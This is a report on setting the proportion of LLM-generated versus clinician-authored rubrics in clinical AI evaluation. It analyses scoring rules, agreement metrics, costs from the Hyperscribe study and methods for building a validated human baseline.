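# Setting the proportion of LLM-generated and clinician-authored criteria in clinical AI evaluation

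## Rubrics, graders and what the proportion measures

Large language models (LLMs) now draft visit notes, summarise patient records and answer health questions. The people who build or buy these systems need to know how good the output is, and to check again each time the system changes. One common method is to have a second LLM check the output against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Clinicians can write the criteria, which takes them many hours, or an LLM can write them for cents. An organisation that uses both has to choose the proportion of each, which affects how much it can test and how far it can trust the results.

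### Why free text needs a rubric

A visit note has no single correct version. Two good notes of the same appointment may share hardly a sentence, and a dangerous note may differ from a good one by a single wrong dose. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models to judge health-care output and describes the limits of older methods. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an output's wording with that of a reference text, which is a poor guide to medical accuracy. Fixed-answer tests leave out the ambiguity of real practice. Expert review remains the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive, so few outputs receive it.

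A rubric splits the expert's overall judgement into statements that someone else can check. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no for each of many small statements.

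HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the large expert-written example of the atomic kind. Its 48,562 criteria were written by 262 physicians for 5,000 health conversations, most of them model-generated. The median conversation has 11 criteria. These figures appear in a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of similar design. *TheraAgent* (2026), which used HealthBench to test a treatment-planning system, reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and 26 kinds of medical training.

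### From criteria to a score

The plainest scoring rule comes from Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a study of an AI system that writes visit notes. Each criterion has a positive weight for its clinical importance. The grader, the language model that applies the rubric, gives each criterion a satisfaction value between 0 (not met) and 1 (fully met). The score is then

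S = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) / (sum of weights)

In a hypothetical visit, a doctor raises a patient's dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, from 10 to 20 mg a day and orders a kidney-function test for two weeks later. The AI-written note records the dose correctly, omits the test and covers the rest of the conversation unevenly.

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfaction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
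| Records the new dose of lisinopril | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Records the kidney-function test due in two weeks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the other clinical content of the conversation | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Does not repeat history already in the chart | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 |

The last two rows imitate a pair of criteria, on completeness and on repetition, that Shah and colleagues required in every rubric. The note scores 60. If the rubric's author had not thought of the kidney test, the same note would score 6 out of 7, or 86. If the author had given the test a weight of 6, the note would score 6 out of 13, or 46. It matters who writes the rubric because these choices change the score even when the note stays the same.

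HealthBench uses a harsher rule, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* with examples from tests of their own company's medical assistant. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, and any result below zero becomes zero. In one example, a user describes a haemophilia patient with an unstoppable joint bleed and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help, 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor and 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant's answer met only the fluid criterion and incurred the deduction, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points and scored zero. Without the negative criterion,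 the same answer would have scored 28%.

Zheng and colleagues instead gave each case 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, though they concede that equal weights do not capture how serious an error is. A score of 60 therefore means different things under these different scoring rules, regardless of who wrote the criteria.

### Author and grader

In rubric-based evaluation, the author decides what the output should contain and how much each item matters, and the grader decides whether a given output contains each item. A vague criterion shifts part of the author's job to the grader. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the grader to work out what "appropriately" means.

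Either job can go to a clinician or to an LLM, and Shah and colleagues go through the four combinations.

They rate having clinicians both write the criteria and grade the answers highest for validity, but rule it out for repeated use because experts would have to read a new set of answers for every version of the system. It is still used as a spot check. For *PanCanBench*, a set of real patients' questions about pancreatic cancer, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) had two oncology fellows grade answers against 424 criteria that fellows had written, to see whether a language model graded as they did.

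**Clinician author, LLM grader.** HealthBench and *PanCanBench* both use clinician-written rubrics and an LLM grader for their main results. Clinicians write each rubric once, and the LLM can then use it to score any number of outputs. However, the grader may interpret a criterion differently from the person who wrote it. Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), a benchmark of visit notes, uses 100 rubrics from a team of medical scribes and a physician assistant. Vals AI found that results varied significantly with the choice of grader model, and that the models penalized small faults, such as a detail in the wrong section of the note, more harshly than people did. After it rewrote the grader's instructions, the grader agreed with the majority human opinion 80.5% of the time, though on only 180 checks. In November 2026 the top three systems on the MedScribe leaderboard were within 0.4 percentage points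 of one another, so a different grader could plausibly change their order.

**LLM author, LLM grader.** This is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to keep up to date. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities. A small language model has written 16,702 criteria for 2,756 of these cases, and a larger one does the grading. The criteria still draw on clinical knowledge, because the model that writes them works from verified physicians' replies to the original questions. Not every LLM author is given such replies. The objection to full automation is that the author and grader may share a blind spot, with no person involved to notice it. Li and colleagues also warn that LLM judges can share failure modes with the systems they judge.

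Having an LLM write the criteria and clinicians grade answers against them is quite useful for an audit. Yan and colleagues had two physicians assess 292 of the LLM-written criteria for accuracy and relevance and then grade answers against them by hand, which let them examine the author model and the grader model separately. Shah and colleagues dismiss this arrangement as inefficient because it uses expert time on the less valuable of the two jobs, and they are right about routine scoring.

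A rubric counts as clinician-authored here if a clinician had the final say over the text, even if the clinician had help writing it. In the study by Shah and colleagues, clinicians could start from a draft pre-filled from the case, provided they kept full authority over the final text. For *PanCanBench*, language models polished and merged the fellows' drafts before another fellow decided which criteria to keep. An LLM-generated rubric goes into use without a clinician's revision.

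### The Hyperscribe study

Shah and colleagues suggest that an organisation should treat the proportion as something to set and adjust. Their system, Hyperscribe, is a documentation agent made by Canvas Medical, an electronic health records company. It turns the conversation during a visit into structured entries in the patient's chart, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and plans.

The study covers 823 cases. Of these, 736 are segments of real encounters with 168 patients, and 87 are synthetic cases that fill gaps in the real material. Each case contains a transcript, the note as it stood when the segment began, and the patient's history. For each case, two of the 20 participating clinicians independently wrote a rubric, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third from the same materials. This produced 1,646 clinician-authored rubrics, with 1 to 15 criteria each, and 823 LLM-generated rubrics, with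 4 to 6. An LLM grader then applied all three rubrics for each case to ten notes from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

Writing a new rubric for every case is laborious, but a companion paper, Shah, Hines and colleagues' *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), explains why the team does it. What counts as a correct note depends on the patient's history, the specialty, the type of visit and the habits of the practice, so no universal rubric would fit. Shah and colleagues cite some outside support for this, an emergency-department study in which raters using a fixed nine-item instrument for note quality showed almost no agreement.

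They propose combining the two kinds of rubric. LLM-generated rubrics, which cost about a thousandth as much, would be used for broad routine testing, and clinician-authored rubrics would be the standard for checking them. They call the proportion of LLM-generated rubrics "a practical lever for governance". Raising it lowers cost and lets an organisation test more, while a "sufficient" number of clinician-authored rubrics keeps the evaluation tied to expert judgement.

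The study does not specify how many rubrics are sufficient, and it leaves the best mix across clinical fields and stages of a system's development to further research. Its experiment could not have settled these questions, because every case used the same ratio of two clinician rubrics to one LLM rubric. The study provides evidence on how the two kinds of rubric compare, and the claim about proportions is an inference from that comparison.

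Canvas Medical funded the study, including the clinicians' rubric writing. Four of the nine authors are employees or contractors of the company and developed Hyperscribe, and the other five were among the clinicians who evaluated it. The study concerns one product inside one records system, and it tests whether notes faithfully record the visit, not whether the care was good. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but an organisation with a different kind of system would need to check that they apply before using them.

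### What the proportion counts

"Two-thirds clinician-authored" accurately describes the rubrics in the Hyperscribe study, but it is misleading as a description of the whole evaluation, because counting something other than rubrics gives a different result.

| What one counts | Clinician part in the Hyperscribe study |
|---|---|
| Rubrics | 1,646 of 2,469, or 67% |
| Cases with at least one clinician-authored rubric | 823 of 823, or 100% |
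| Criteria | About two-thirds, if both kinds of rubric average about five criteria |
| Weight in the final score | 67% if a case's three rubric scores count equally; 100% if only the clinicians' rubrics set the reported score |

Every case had both a clinician-authored and an LLM-generated rubric, so "two-thirds" does not mean that a third of the cases went without a clinician's attention. Producing both is expensive, but it suits a study whose purpose is to compare them. An organisation that wants LLM-generated rubrics to save money will leave many cases with no clinician rubric.

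Suppose a hospital has 100 cases. Clinicians write rubrics of ten criteria each for 20 of them, and a model writes rubrics of five criteria each for the other 80. The clinician share is 20% by rubrics and by cases, but 33% by criteria (200 of 600). How much weight the clinician rubrics carry in the final result depends on how the hospital combines the scores. If it scores each case out of 100 and averages the cases, every rubric counts equally, whatever its length, and the clinician rubrics carry 20% of the weight. If it pools all the criteria at equal weight, they carry 33%.

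Then suppose the hospital also has the model write rubrics for the 20 clinician cases, so that it can compare the two kinds of rubric on the same cases. The clinicians' share falls to 17% (20 of 120 rubrics), although the hospital has lost no clinical judgement and can now check its model.

A single rubric can also mix clinician-written and model-written criteria. If a clinician writes three criteria with a weight of 5 each and a model adds six with a weight of 2 each, the clinician has written a third of the criteria but controls 56% of the score (15 of 27 points). A policy that sets a minimum clinician share must therefore say whether it counts rubrics, criteria or points, or someone could meet it by choosing whichever gives the highest share. In this report, "clinician share" means the share of rubrics unless stated otherwise.

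### Two measures of agreement

Whether a model's rubrics can substitute for a clinician's depends on how closely the two agree. Researchers report this agreement mainly in two forms.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. If a clinician's rubric ranks four notes A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a model's rubric ranks them A, C, B, D, the rubrics order five of the six pairs alike and one, B and C, differently, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With ten notes per case, as in the Hyperscribe study, there are 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.42 means that the rubrics order about 32 pairs alike and 13 differently, if there are no ties. This is more agreement than chance would produce, but far too little to make the rubrics interchangeable. Many of the study's agreement figures are about this size, including those between two clinicians.

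Tau does not depend on how high the scores are. One rubric could give every note a score 20 points higher than another rubric does, and tau would still be 1. This difference doesn't matter when choosing between two versions of a system, but it is serious for someone who has decided to deploy only above a score of 90.

Macro-F1 compares a grader's yes-or-no judgements on individual criteria with a clinician's. It is used because percentage agreement can be high even for a grader that always gives the same answer. Suppose a clinician marks eight of ten criteria as met and two as not met. A grader that always answers "met" agrees with the clinician on 80% of them but detects no failures. A grader that gets seven of the eight right and one of the two right also agrees on 80%. The F1 score for an answer is twice the number of criteria where both gave that answer, divided by the number of times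 the clinician gave it plus the number of times the grader gave it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

- For the grader that always says "met", the two values are 16/18 = 0.89 and 0, so macro-F1 is 0.44.
- For the grader that made one mistake of each kind, they are 14/16 = 0.88 and 2/4 = 0.50, so macro-F1 is 0.69.

The correction matters because most criteria are met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements of answers against 34 of the benchmark's shared criteria, and 77% were "met". A grader that always returned "met" would match 77% of the judgements and have a macro-F1 of about 0.44, compared with 0.709 for HealthBench's actual grader, GPT-4.1.

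Shah and colleagues use tau to compare rubric authors, applying the same grader to every rubric, while HealthBench uses macro-F1 to compare graders on fixed criteria. A grader could therefore reach a macro-F1 of 1 on a rubric that never mentions the kidney test.

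## What each kind of rubric costs and what it covers

Shah and colleagues put the cost of a clinician-authored rubric at about $29.50 and an LLM-generated one at about $0.02, a gap they call roughly a thousandfold. The order of magnitude is right, but the clinician figure to budget with is closer to $56.

### Rebuilding the thousandfold figure

Twenty clinicians logged 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each (919 × 60 / 3,108). At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume, the clinicians' time cost $91,900, or about $29.50 per rubric. Besides writing rubrics, the hours include training, reading the transcript and the patient's history, picking the best and worst of several AI-written notes, and reviewing the scores.

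Generating the 823 LLM rubrics with o3 used about 2.05 million input tokens and 1.23 million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill). At $2 and $8 per million, the input cost $4.10 and the output $9.84. The total is about $14, or 1.7 cents per rubric, which rounds to the published $0.02. Shah and colleagues say they also assumed a fivefold overhead for the model's hidden reasoning. The $14 total is correct only if the 1.23 million output tokens already include that overhead. If they don't, the total was about $53, or 6.5 cents per rubric.

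The clinician figure needs a bigger correction. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, about seven per case. Roughly 3,060 passed a validation test, which required a rubric to score the clinician's preferred note above the rejected one, and the study used only 1,646 of those. Dividing the same 919 hours by the number of rubrics used gives 33.5 minutes, or about $56, per rubric.

Both Hyperscribe papers give 3,060 validated rubrics in one place and 3,108 in another, without explanation, though the difference changes the price by only about 50 cents. In the governance paper, Shah and colleagues also write that the experiments used 2,469 of the 3,108, which cannot be right because the 2,469 include the 823 that o3 wrote.

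The safer planning figure is $56, the amount the study paid for each clinician rubric that was used to score anything. An organisation that used every valid rubric could get close to $30 per rubric. A budget based on clinicians' own time estimates, a median of 18 minutes per case, would run out a little over halfway through the work.

With these corrections, a clinician rubric in use cost about 3,300 times as much as an LLM-generated one, or about 860 times as much if the token count omitted o3's reasoning tokens. "A thousandfold" is a fair description of that range. However, the clinicians' rubrics had passed a test that nobody applied to the model's, so the two are not directly comparable. The ratio also falls sharply if a clinician reads the LLM-generated rubric, because five minutes of reading at $100 an hour costs $8.33, nearly 500 times the cost of generating the rubric.

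### One-off and recurring costs

Writing rubrics is only one part of the bill. The rest, as Shah and colleagues report it, hardly depends on who wrote them.

| Item | Cost | When it arises | Does the clinician share change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 736 real cases | $317 | Once | No |
| Generating 87 synthetic cases | $3 | Once | No |
| Clinician-authored rubrics | 919 hours, or $91,900 | Once | Yes |
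| LLM-generated rubrics | $14 | Once | Yes, by a few dollars |
| Generating about 57,000 notes | $15,000 | With every version | No |
| Grading those notes | $10,000 | With every version | No, if each case keeps the same number of rubrics of similar length |

The last two items total about $25,000 over seven versions of Hyperscribe, or roughly $3,600 a version. At that rate, the total cost of testing would exceed the clinicians' one-off cost only after about 26 versions. If an organisation used only LLM-generated rubrics, its first round of testing would cost about 250 times as much as the rubrics. Such an organisation would save more by generating fewer notes per case, or by choosing a cheaper grader, than by spending even less on writing rubrics.

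Cheaper graders can be good enough. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared candidate graders with physicians' judgements on 997 criteria. The commercial models cost from $0.0008 to $0.006 per judgement. The cheapest agreed with the physicians almost as well as the most expensive, scoring 0.846 against 0.850 on a measure similar to macro-F1. Hyperscribe's grading works out at about $0.006 per criterion, at the top of that range.

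Reusing a rubric recoups the one-off cost of writing it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 criteria that HealthBench's physicians had already written. At the prices Hisada and colleagues found, that many judgements would cost between $35 and $240. A rubric can be reused however often the AI system changes, but it may need revision when a new guideline comes out or when it is used in another country. About three-quarters of the criteria that Hisada and colleagues carried over to Japan ended up worded differently from a plain machine translation.

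### Authoring times elsewhere

Hyperscribe's clinicians were quick by the standards of other projects. Hours make a better comparison than money here, because pay varies so widely.

| Project | Expert time per case | Criteria per case | Minutes per criterion | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscribe | 34 minutes per rubric in use | 5 (median) | 7 | Training, case review, rejected and unused rubrics |
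| JHealthBench-L | 1 hour (planned) | 13 | 5 | Editing a model's draft, plus two reviews |
| ClinConsensus | 14 to 16 hours | 30 | 28 to 32 | Writing the case, the rubric and a reference answer, plus review |
| ResearchRubrics | 28 hours | 26 | 65 | Writing the task and the rubric, plus two rounds of review |

The last row, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is not clinical. It reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour on 101 research tasks, with 2,593 criteria written without help from a language model. *ResearchRubrics* and ClinConsensus took longest partly because their experts had to invent or develop the cases. The Hyperscribe clinicians started from recorded visits and could begin with a pre-filled rubric. A hospital with its own recordings can plan on something like the Hyperscribe figure, while one that also needs clinicians to write the cases should expect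 a figure many times higher.

Clinicians' pay affects the cost just as much. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ClinConsensus cost approximately 1.6 million yuan to build for 2,500 cases. They report a total of 34,600 to 39,600 hours of work, which implies about 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or roughly $6. At Hyperscribe's rate of $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $3.5 million or more. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for about 30 minutes of comparing two answers and verifying a rubric, and described this as well above the market rate for text annotation. At $6 an hour, a Hyperscribe clinician rubric would have cost about $3.35, some 200 times the model's price. The thousandfold claim therefore holds for American clinical wages but may not hold elsewhere.

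### What the savings buy

Coverage means how many cases, specialties, system versions and kinds of error an evaluation reaches. Cheap rubrics help most with the first two. The Hyperscribe cases span 35 specialty categories, but primary care, psychiatry and oncology are the most common, and only 4.4% of the cases, about 36, are high-acuity. If 10% of notes on such patients leave out something serious, an estimate from 36 cases has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish a good system from a dangerous one. With 360 cases, the margin falls to about 3 points. Clinician rubrics for the extra 324 cases would cost about $18,000, and LLM-generated ones less than $6.

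The extra cases need to come from new patients where possible, because a fifth segment from one of Hyperscribe's 168 patients adds less than a first segment from another patient.

LLMs can also write rubrics for new cases as they appear, as one does for LiveMedBench across 38 specialties and two languages. New cases matter because a model may have seen older published ones during training. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models and found that 84% of them did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. At the pace of Hyperscribe's clinicians, writing one rubric for each of LiveMedBench's 2,756 cases would take about 1,540 hours. But this wider coverage comes with little human checking, as the two physicians audited only 50 cases, under 2% of the total.

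Using LLMs to write rubrics can indirectly allow more frequent regression tests, which are repeat tests to confirm that a change has not broken anything. A clinician's rubric costs no more to rerun than an LLM's, but having an LLM write the rubric saves money that can pay for more tests. Frequent testing is valuable because the quality of a clinical product can shift for reasons outside its developer's work. Hyperscribe's largest improvement, from a median score of about 83% to about 95%, coincided with an update to the underlying models, and a later update could as easily lower the score.

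### Synthetic cases

Where real cases are scarce, a model can write the case as well as the rubric. Shah and colleagues used their 87 synthetic cases to fill gaps such as serious mental illness, complex primary care and medication management. Each synthetic case cost about 3 cents to generate, compared with 43 cents for a real one. Both figures cover only computing, not staff time such as manually checking that patient details had been removed from the real cases.

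Clinicians who did not know where a case came from then judged whether it was real. Shah and colleagues report that the clinicians recognised synthetic cases in 95 of 110 judgements (86.4%). This overstates how well they could tell the two apart, because they also often called real cases synthetic. They identified real cases correctly in only 63.5% of judgements, and when they called a case synthetic, they were right only 30% of the time (95 of 313). Still, they noticed clear differences in the synthetic transcripts, including polished language, speakers who never interrupted each other and, in some cases, drugs that don't exist.

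Synthetic conversations in which everyone speaks in turn and keeps to the point probably make a case too easy. In live use, Hyperscribe recorded a relative's psychiatric history as the patient's own, and a tidy conversation gives a system fewer chances to make such a mistake. Using LLM-generated rubrics to score synthetic cases adds a second problem. In this study o3 wrote both, so anything it tends to omit about a disease could be missing from both the patient's story and the criteria. Shah and colleagues conclude that synthetic cases are useful for coverage but cannot fully replace real encounters. An organisation that uses synthetic cases should report their scores separately, and these cases warrant more of clinicians' time than their price suggests.

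### Errors that no criterion mentions

Adding cases does not help detect an error that none of the criteria address. Suppose that 5% of AI-written notes omit a follow-up test, as the note from the hypothetical visit omitted a kidney-function test. Suppose also that a model's rubrics never include a criterion for such a test and that clinicians' rubrics always do. In 5,000 cases, LLM-generated rubrics would find none of the 250 omissions, while clinician rubrics on a random 250 cases would find about 12, which is more than enough to show that the problem exists. Real differences between LLM and clinician rubrics are less absolute, but the example shows why a small clinician share can contribute far more to error detection than its size suggests.

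Clinician-written rubrics can also miss medical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one medical error at a time in otherwise unchanged answers, then scored both versions with the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench and HealthBench Professional and the model-written rubrics of LiveMedBench. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. HealthBench had the best result, with the original answer winning 60% of pairs when each tie counted as half a win, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the planted errors, and about 80% of their judgements were that the error would change diagnosis or management.

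Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, and the order of difficulty across error types was similar in the two larger benchmarks. Clinicians and LLMs both struggle to predict which number an answer will get wrong. Extra criteria helped only if they named the specific fact the error had changed. The errors were planted, and natural ones may be distributed differently, but the result is evidence against spending the savings on longer rubrics of the same sort.

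Farrow and colleagues got better results by breaking each answer into separate claims and searching for evidence on each. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, so somebody would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

A rubric that scores the finished note cannot detect workflow problems, whether a clinician or an LLM wrote the rubric. Of 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe in live practice, 22 concerned the workflow, such as a recording that the user could not stop while it was paused.

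### A budget for 5,000 cases

The table below applies the Hyperscribe figures to an evaluation of 5,000 existing cases with one rubric each. A clinician rubric takes 33.5 minutes at $100 an hour, and o3 writes the rest at 1.7 cents each. The months are based on a panel that works about 184 hours a month combined, as the Hyperscribe clinicians did. The last column adds four rounds of testing at about $15,900 each, with ten outputs per case.

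| Cases with a clinician rubric | Clinician hours | Months | Cost of writing all rubrics | Total with four rounds of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (5,000) | 2,792 | 15 | $279,200 | $342,800 |
| 50% (2,500) | 1,396 | 8 | $139,600 | $203,300 |
| 20% (1,000) | 558 | 3 | $55,900 | $119,500 |
| 5% (250) | 140 | Under 1 | $14,000 | $77,700 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | $85 | $63,700 |

If the organisation could use every valid rubric, clinician hours and their cost would fall by nearly half. If it generated one output per case instead of ten, each round of testing would cost about $1,600. Neither estimate includes engineers' time or the second clinician some cases will need for a human baseline.

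Time will matter more than money for many organisations, because a panel that needs 15 months to write its rubrics may finish after the system has been through several versions. Shah and colleagues name the availability of experts as the main constraint on coverage.

Cutting the clinician share from 100% to 20% achieves most of the possible saving, about $223,000, which is enough for 14 more rounds of testing on all 5,000 cases. Having the model write a second rubric for each of the 1,000 clinician cases, to compare the two kinds, adds only $17 plus about $580 a round in grading. Going from 5% to 0% saves another $14,000, or 18% of the total, but leaves the organisation with no clinician rubrics for checking the model's. Cost alone is therefore a strong reason to avoid a clinician share of 100%, but only a weak reason to choose zero. The choice of a share in between depends on how closely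 the two kinds of rubric agree, which is added to the calculation later.

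## Building a validated human baseline

Judging whether a model's rubric can stand in for a clinician's requires measuring how far clinicians agree with each other. Suppose a model's rubric and a clinician's rubric rank the same ten notes with a Kendall's tau of 0.42. If two clinicians' rubrics usually agree at 0.80 on notes like these, the model is a poor substitute for a clinician. If they usually agree at 0.42, the model's ranking is as close to the clinician's as a colleague's would be.

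How much clinicians agree with each other depends heavily on the task. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and judged whether a model had appropriately refused what the patient wanted. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.895. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty, and their kappa was 0.47. The panel of LLMs in *SycoEval-EM* had a kappa of 0.77 with one of its physicians, which is lower than the two physicians' agreement on refusals but would be far higher than the two clinicians' agreement on uncertainty.

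Matching the human baseline is also a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose each clinician's scores correlate at 0.7 with the scores a large panel would agree on, and clinicians' errors are independent. Two such clinicians correlate with each other at only 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). An LLM that correlates with them at 0.49 is therefore about as accurate as one clinician, while an LLM that reproduced the panel's scores exactly would correlate with them at 0.7. A model can also exceed the human figure simply by being more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect this happened in another medical benchmark, MedHELM, where a panel of LLMs agreed with clinicians slightly more (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43).

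### Separate baselines for authors and graders

An organisation needs to measure how much clinicians disagree, both about what a rubric should contain and about whether an output meets a given criterion.

| Question | What the clinicians do | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model write the rubric? | Two clinicians each write a rubric for the same case, and one grader applies both | Kendall's tau between the two rankings |
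| Can a model apply the rubric? | Two clinicians judge the same output against the same criteria | Macro-F1, kappa or a correlation |

The authoring baseline matters most for setting the clinician share, and the Hyperscribe study is the main source for it. Rubrics written by its clinicians agreed with each other at a median tau of 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the system version. HealthBench, ClinConsensus and most other published work measure only agreement in grading, so their figures cannot serve as an authoring baseline. Those figures are still useful because a grader that misreads criteria distorts scores from both clinician-authored and LLM-generated rubrics.

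### The procedure

1. Draw cases at random from the population the evaluation will cover, with extra cases from small but risky groups such as high-acuity visits. Use outputs that vary in quality about as much as the system's real outputs do.
2. Have two clinicians write a rubric for each case without seeing each other's work.
3. Check that each rubric, as the grader applies it, reproduces its author's own preference between outputs.
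4. Score the same outputs with both rubrics, calculate agreement for each case, and report the median and the spread.
5. Before anyone tunes a prompt or chooses a model, set some of the cases aside and keep them unseen.

The mix of outputs can change the baseline by itself. Clinicians easily agree on a set with one excellent note and nine very poor ones, but they may rank ten nearly identical notes almost at random. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the spread of the scores alongside any agreement figure.

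The two clinicians can easily lose their independence from each other. If both start from the same pre-filled draft, some of their agreement comes from the draft. The compulsory criteria on completeness and repetition in the Hyperscribe study have a similar effect, because they make up two of the five criteria in a typical rubric. An organisation that requires shared criteria should calculate agreement with and without them.

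The baseline also depends on which clinicians are compared. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the paper's author and one of the clinicians gave the same verdict on 47 of 50 items, a kappa of 0.88. If the study had used that pair as its baseline, human agreement would have looked nearly twice as high as it did between the two independent clinicians. People who built the system or designed the evaluation should not supply the baseline, and rotating pairs from a larger pool keeps the result from depending on two people's habits.

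An overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating an LLM judge on each criterion separately. Case-specific rubrics have few criteria in common, but an organisation can group the criteria by type, such as medication doses, follow-up and style, and validate the judge on each type.

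If a team adjusts its rubric-writing prompt until the model agrees with clinicians on 200 cases, it still needs unseen cases to test the prompt, because agreement on those 200 is weak evidence that the model will agree with them on others. The team should split cases by patient, not by visit, since one patient can supply several cases. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of LLM judges, Han and Kim (2026) similarly kept all items from the same article or conversation on one side of the split, and they did not extract the human labels for the test portion until they had fixed every setting.

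### The best-worst test

Shah and colleagues accepted a clinician's rubric only if it reproduced the clinician's own opinion of the notes. For each case, the clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote the rubric. The LLM grader scored both notes three times. The rubric passed if

lowest score of the preferred note > highest score of the rejected note

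In the hypothetical lisinopril visit, the rubric gives the kidney-function test 3 of its 10 points. The clinician prefers a note that records both the new dose and the test, and rejects one that omits the test. How the clinician words the 3-point criterion can affect whether the rubric passes.

| Wording of the 3-point criterion | Preferred note, three runs | Rejected note, three runs | Lowest preferred against highest rejected | Result |
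|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Records the kidney-function test due in two weeks" | 90, 100, 90 | 60, 70, 60 | 90 > 70 | Pass |
| "Gives an appropriate follow-up plan" | 90, 100, 90 | 60, 90, 60 | 90 = 90 | Fail |

With the vaguer wording, the grader once gave the rejected note credit for a line about returning to the clinic, which added 30 points. The preferred note still leads on average, 93 to 70, but the rubric fails because the result could depend on which run was used.

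Hyperscribe's grader seldom varied this much. When it scored a note twice with the same clinician-written rubric, the median difference was zero, and 95% of the differences were 8 points or less. These figures come from rubrics that had already passed, so they may understate the variation, but they suggest that most failures had a different cause. Of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians wrote, about 2,700 failed, probably because they gave the two notes scores that were too close or in the wrong order.

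A pass shows that the rubric and the grader together reproduce the author's preference between two particular notes. The check is useful for catching criteria that the grader cannot apply, but a pass is limited evidence of a rubric's quality because a rubric whose scores had nothing to do with note quality would still score the preferred note higher about half the time. An author who could submit three such rubrics would have an almost 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.5³). About 53% of the clinicians' rubrics passed, so the pass rate alone would not distinguish them from guesswork.

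The size of the gap is better evidence. On the accepted rubrics, the preferred note scored a median of 83% higher than the rejected one, which would rarely happen by chance. But the clinicians had seen both notes before they wrote the criteria, and could have fitted the rubric to that pair. A stricter test would use two further notes that the clinician ranks only after finishing the rubric, which would add a few minutes per case.

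No version of the test can show that the preference is right. A clinician who values brevity might prefer the shorter note, which leaves out the kidney test, and write a rubric that heavily rewards brevity. That rubric would pass, and so would a colleague's rubric that ranks the same two notes in the opposite order. The test also cannot detect a missing criterion if both notes omit the same thing. The baseline therefore needs a second clinician, and agreement between the two has to be measured separately from each rubric's validity.

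Some clinicians found the test artificial. One told Shah and colleagues that certain cases felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring method. When two notes are equally good, a forced choice records a preference the clinician doesn't hold, and the clinician writing the criteria has to exaggerate a trivial point until the scores differ. Two clinicians forced to choose will often disagree, which lowers the human baseline and makes any LLM compared with it look better. The simplest remedy is to let clinicians answer "no meaningful difference" and to report those cases separately.

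Clinicians also said that treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up and imaging orders, were hard to turn into criteria, and one reviewer described the resulting rubrics as "very generic". The kidney test falls into this category. Clinicians still reported high confidence in the survey, giving a median of 4 out of 5 when asked whether their rubrics captured what a correct note should contain.

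### How far physicians agree when they grade

HealthBench's meta-evaluation, which checks graders against physicians, used 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 is comparable to the physicians' own scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and obtained 0.707 for GPT-4.1 with physicians and 0.681 for physicians with each other.

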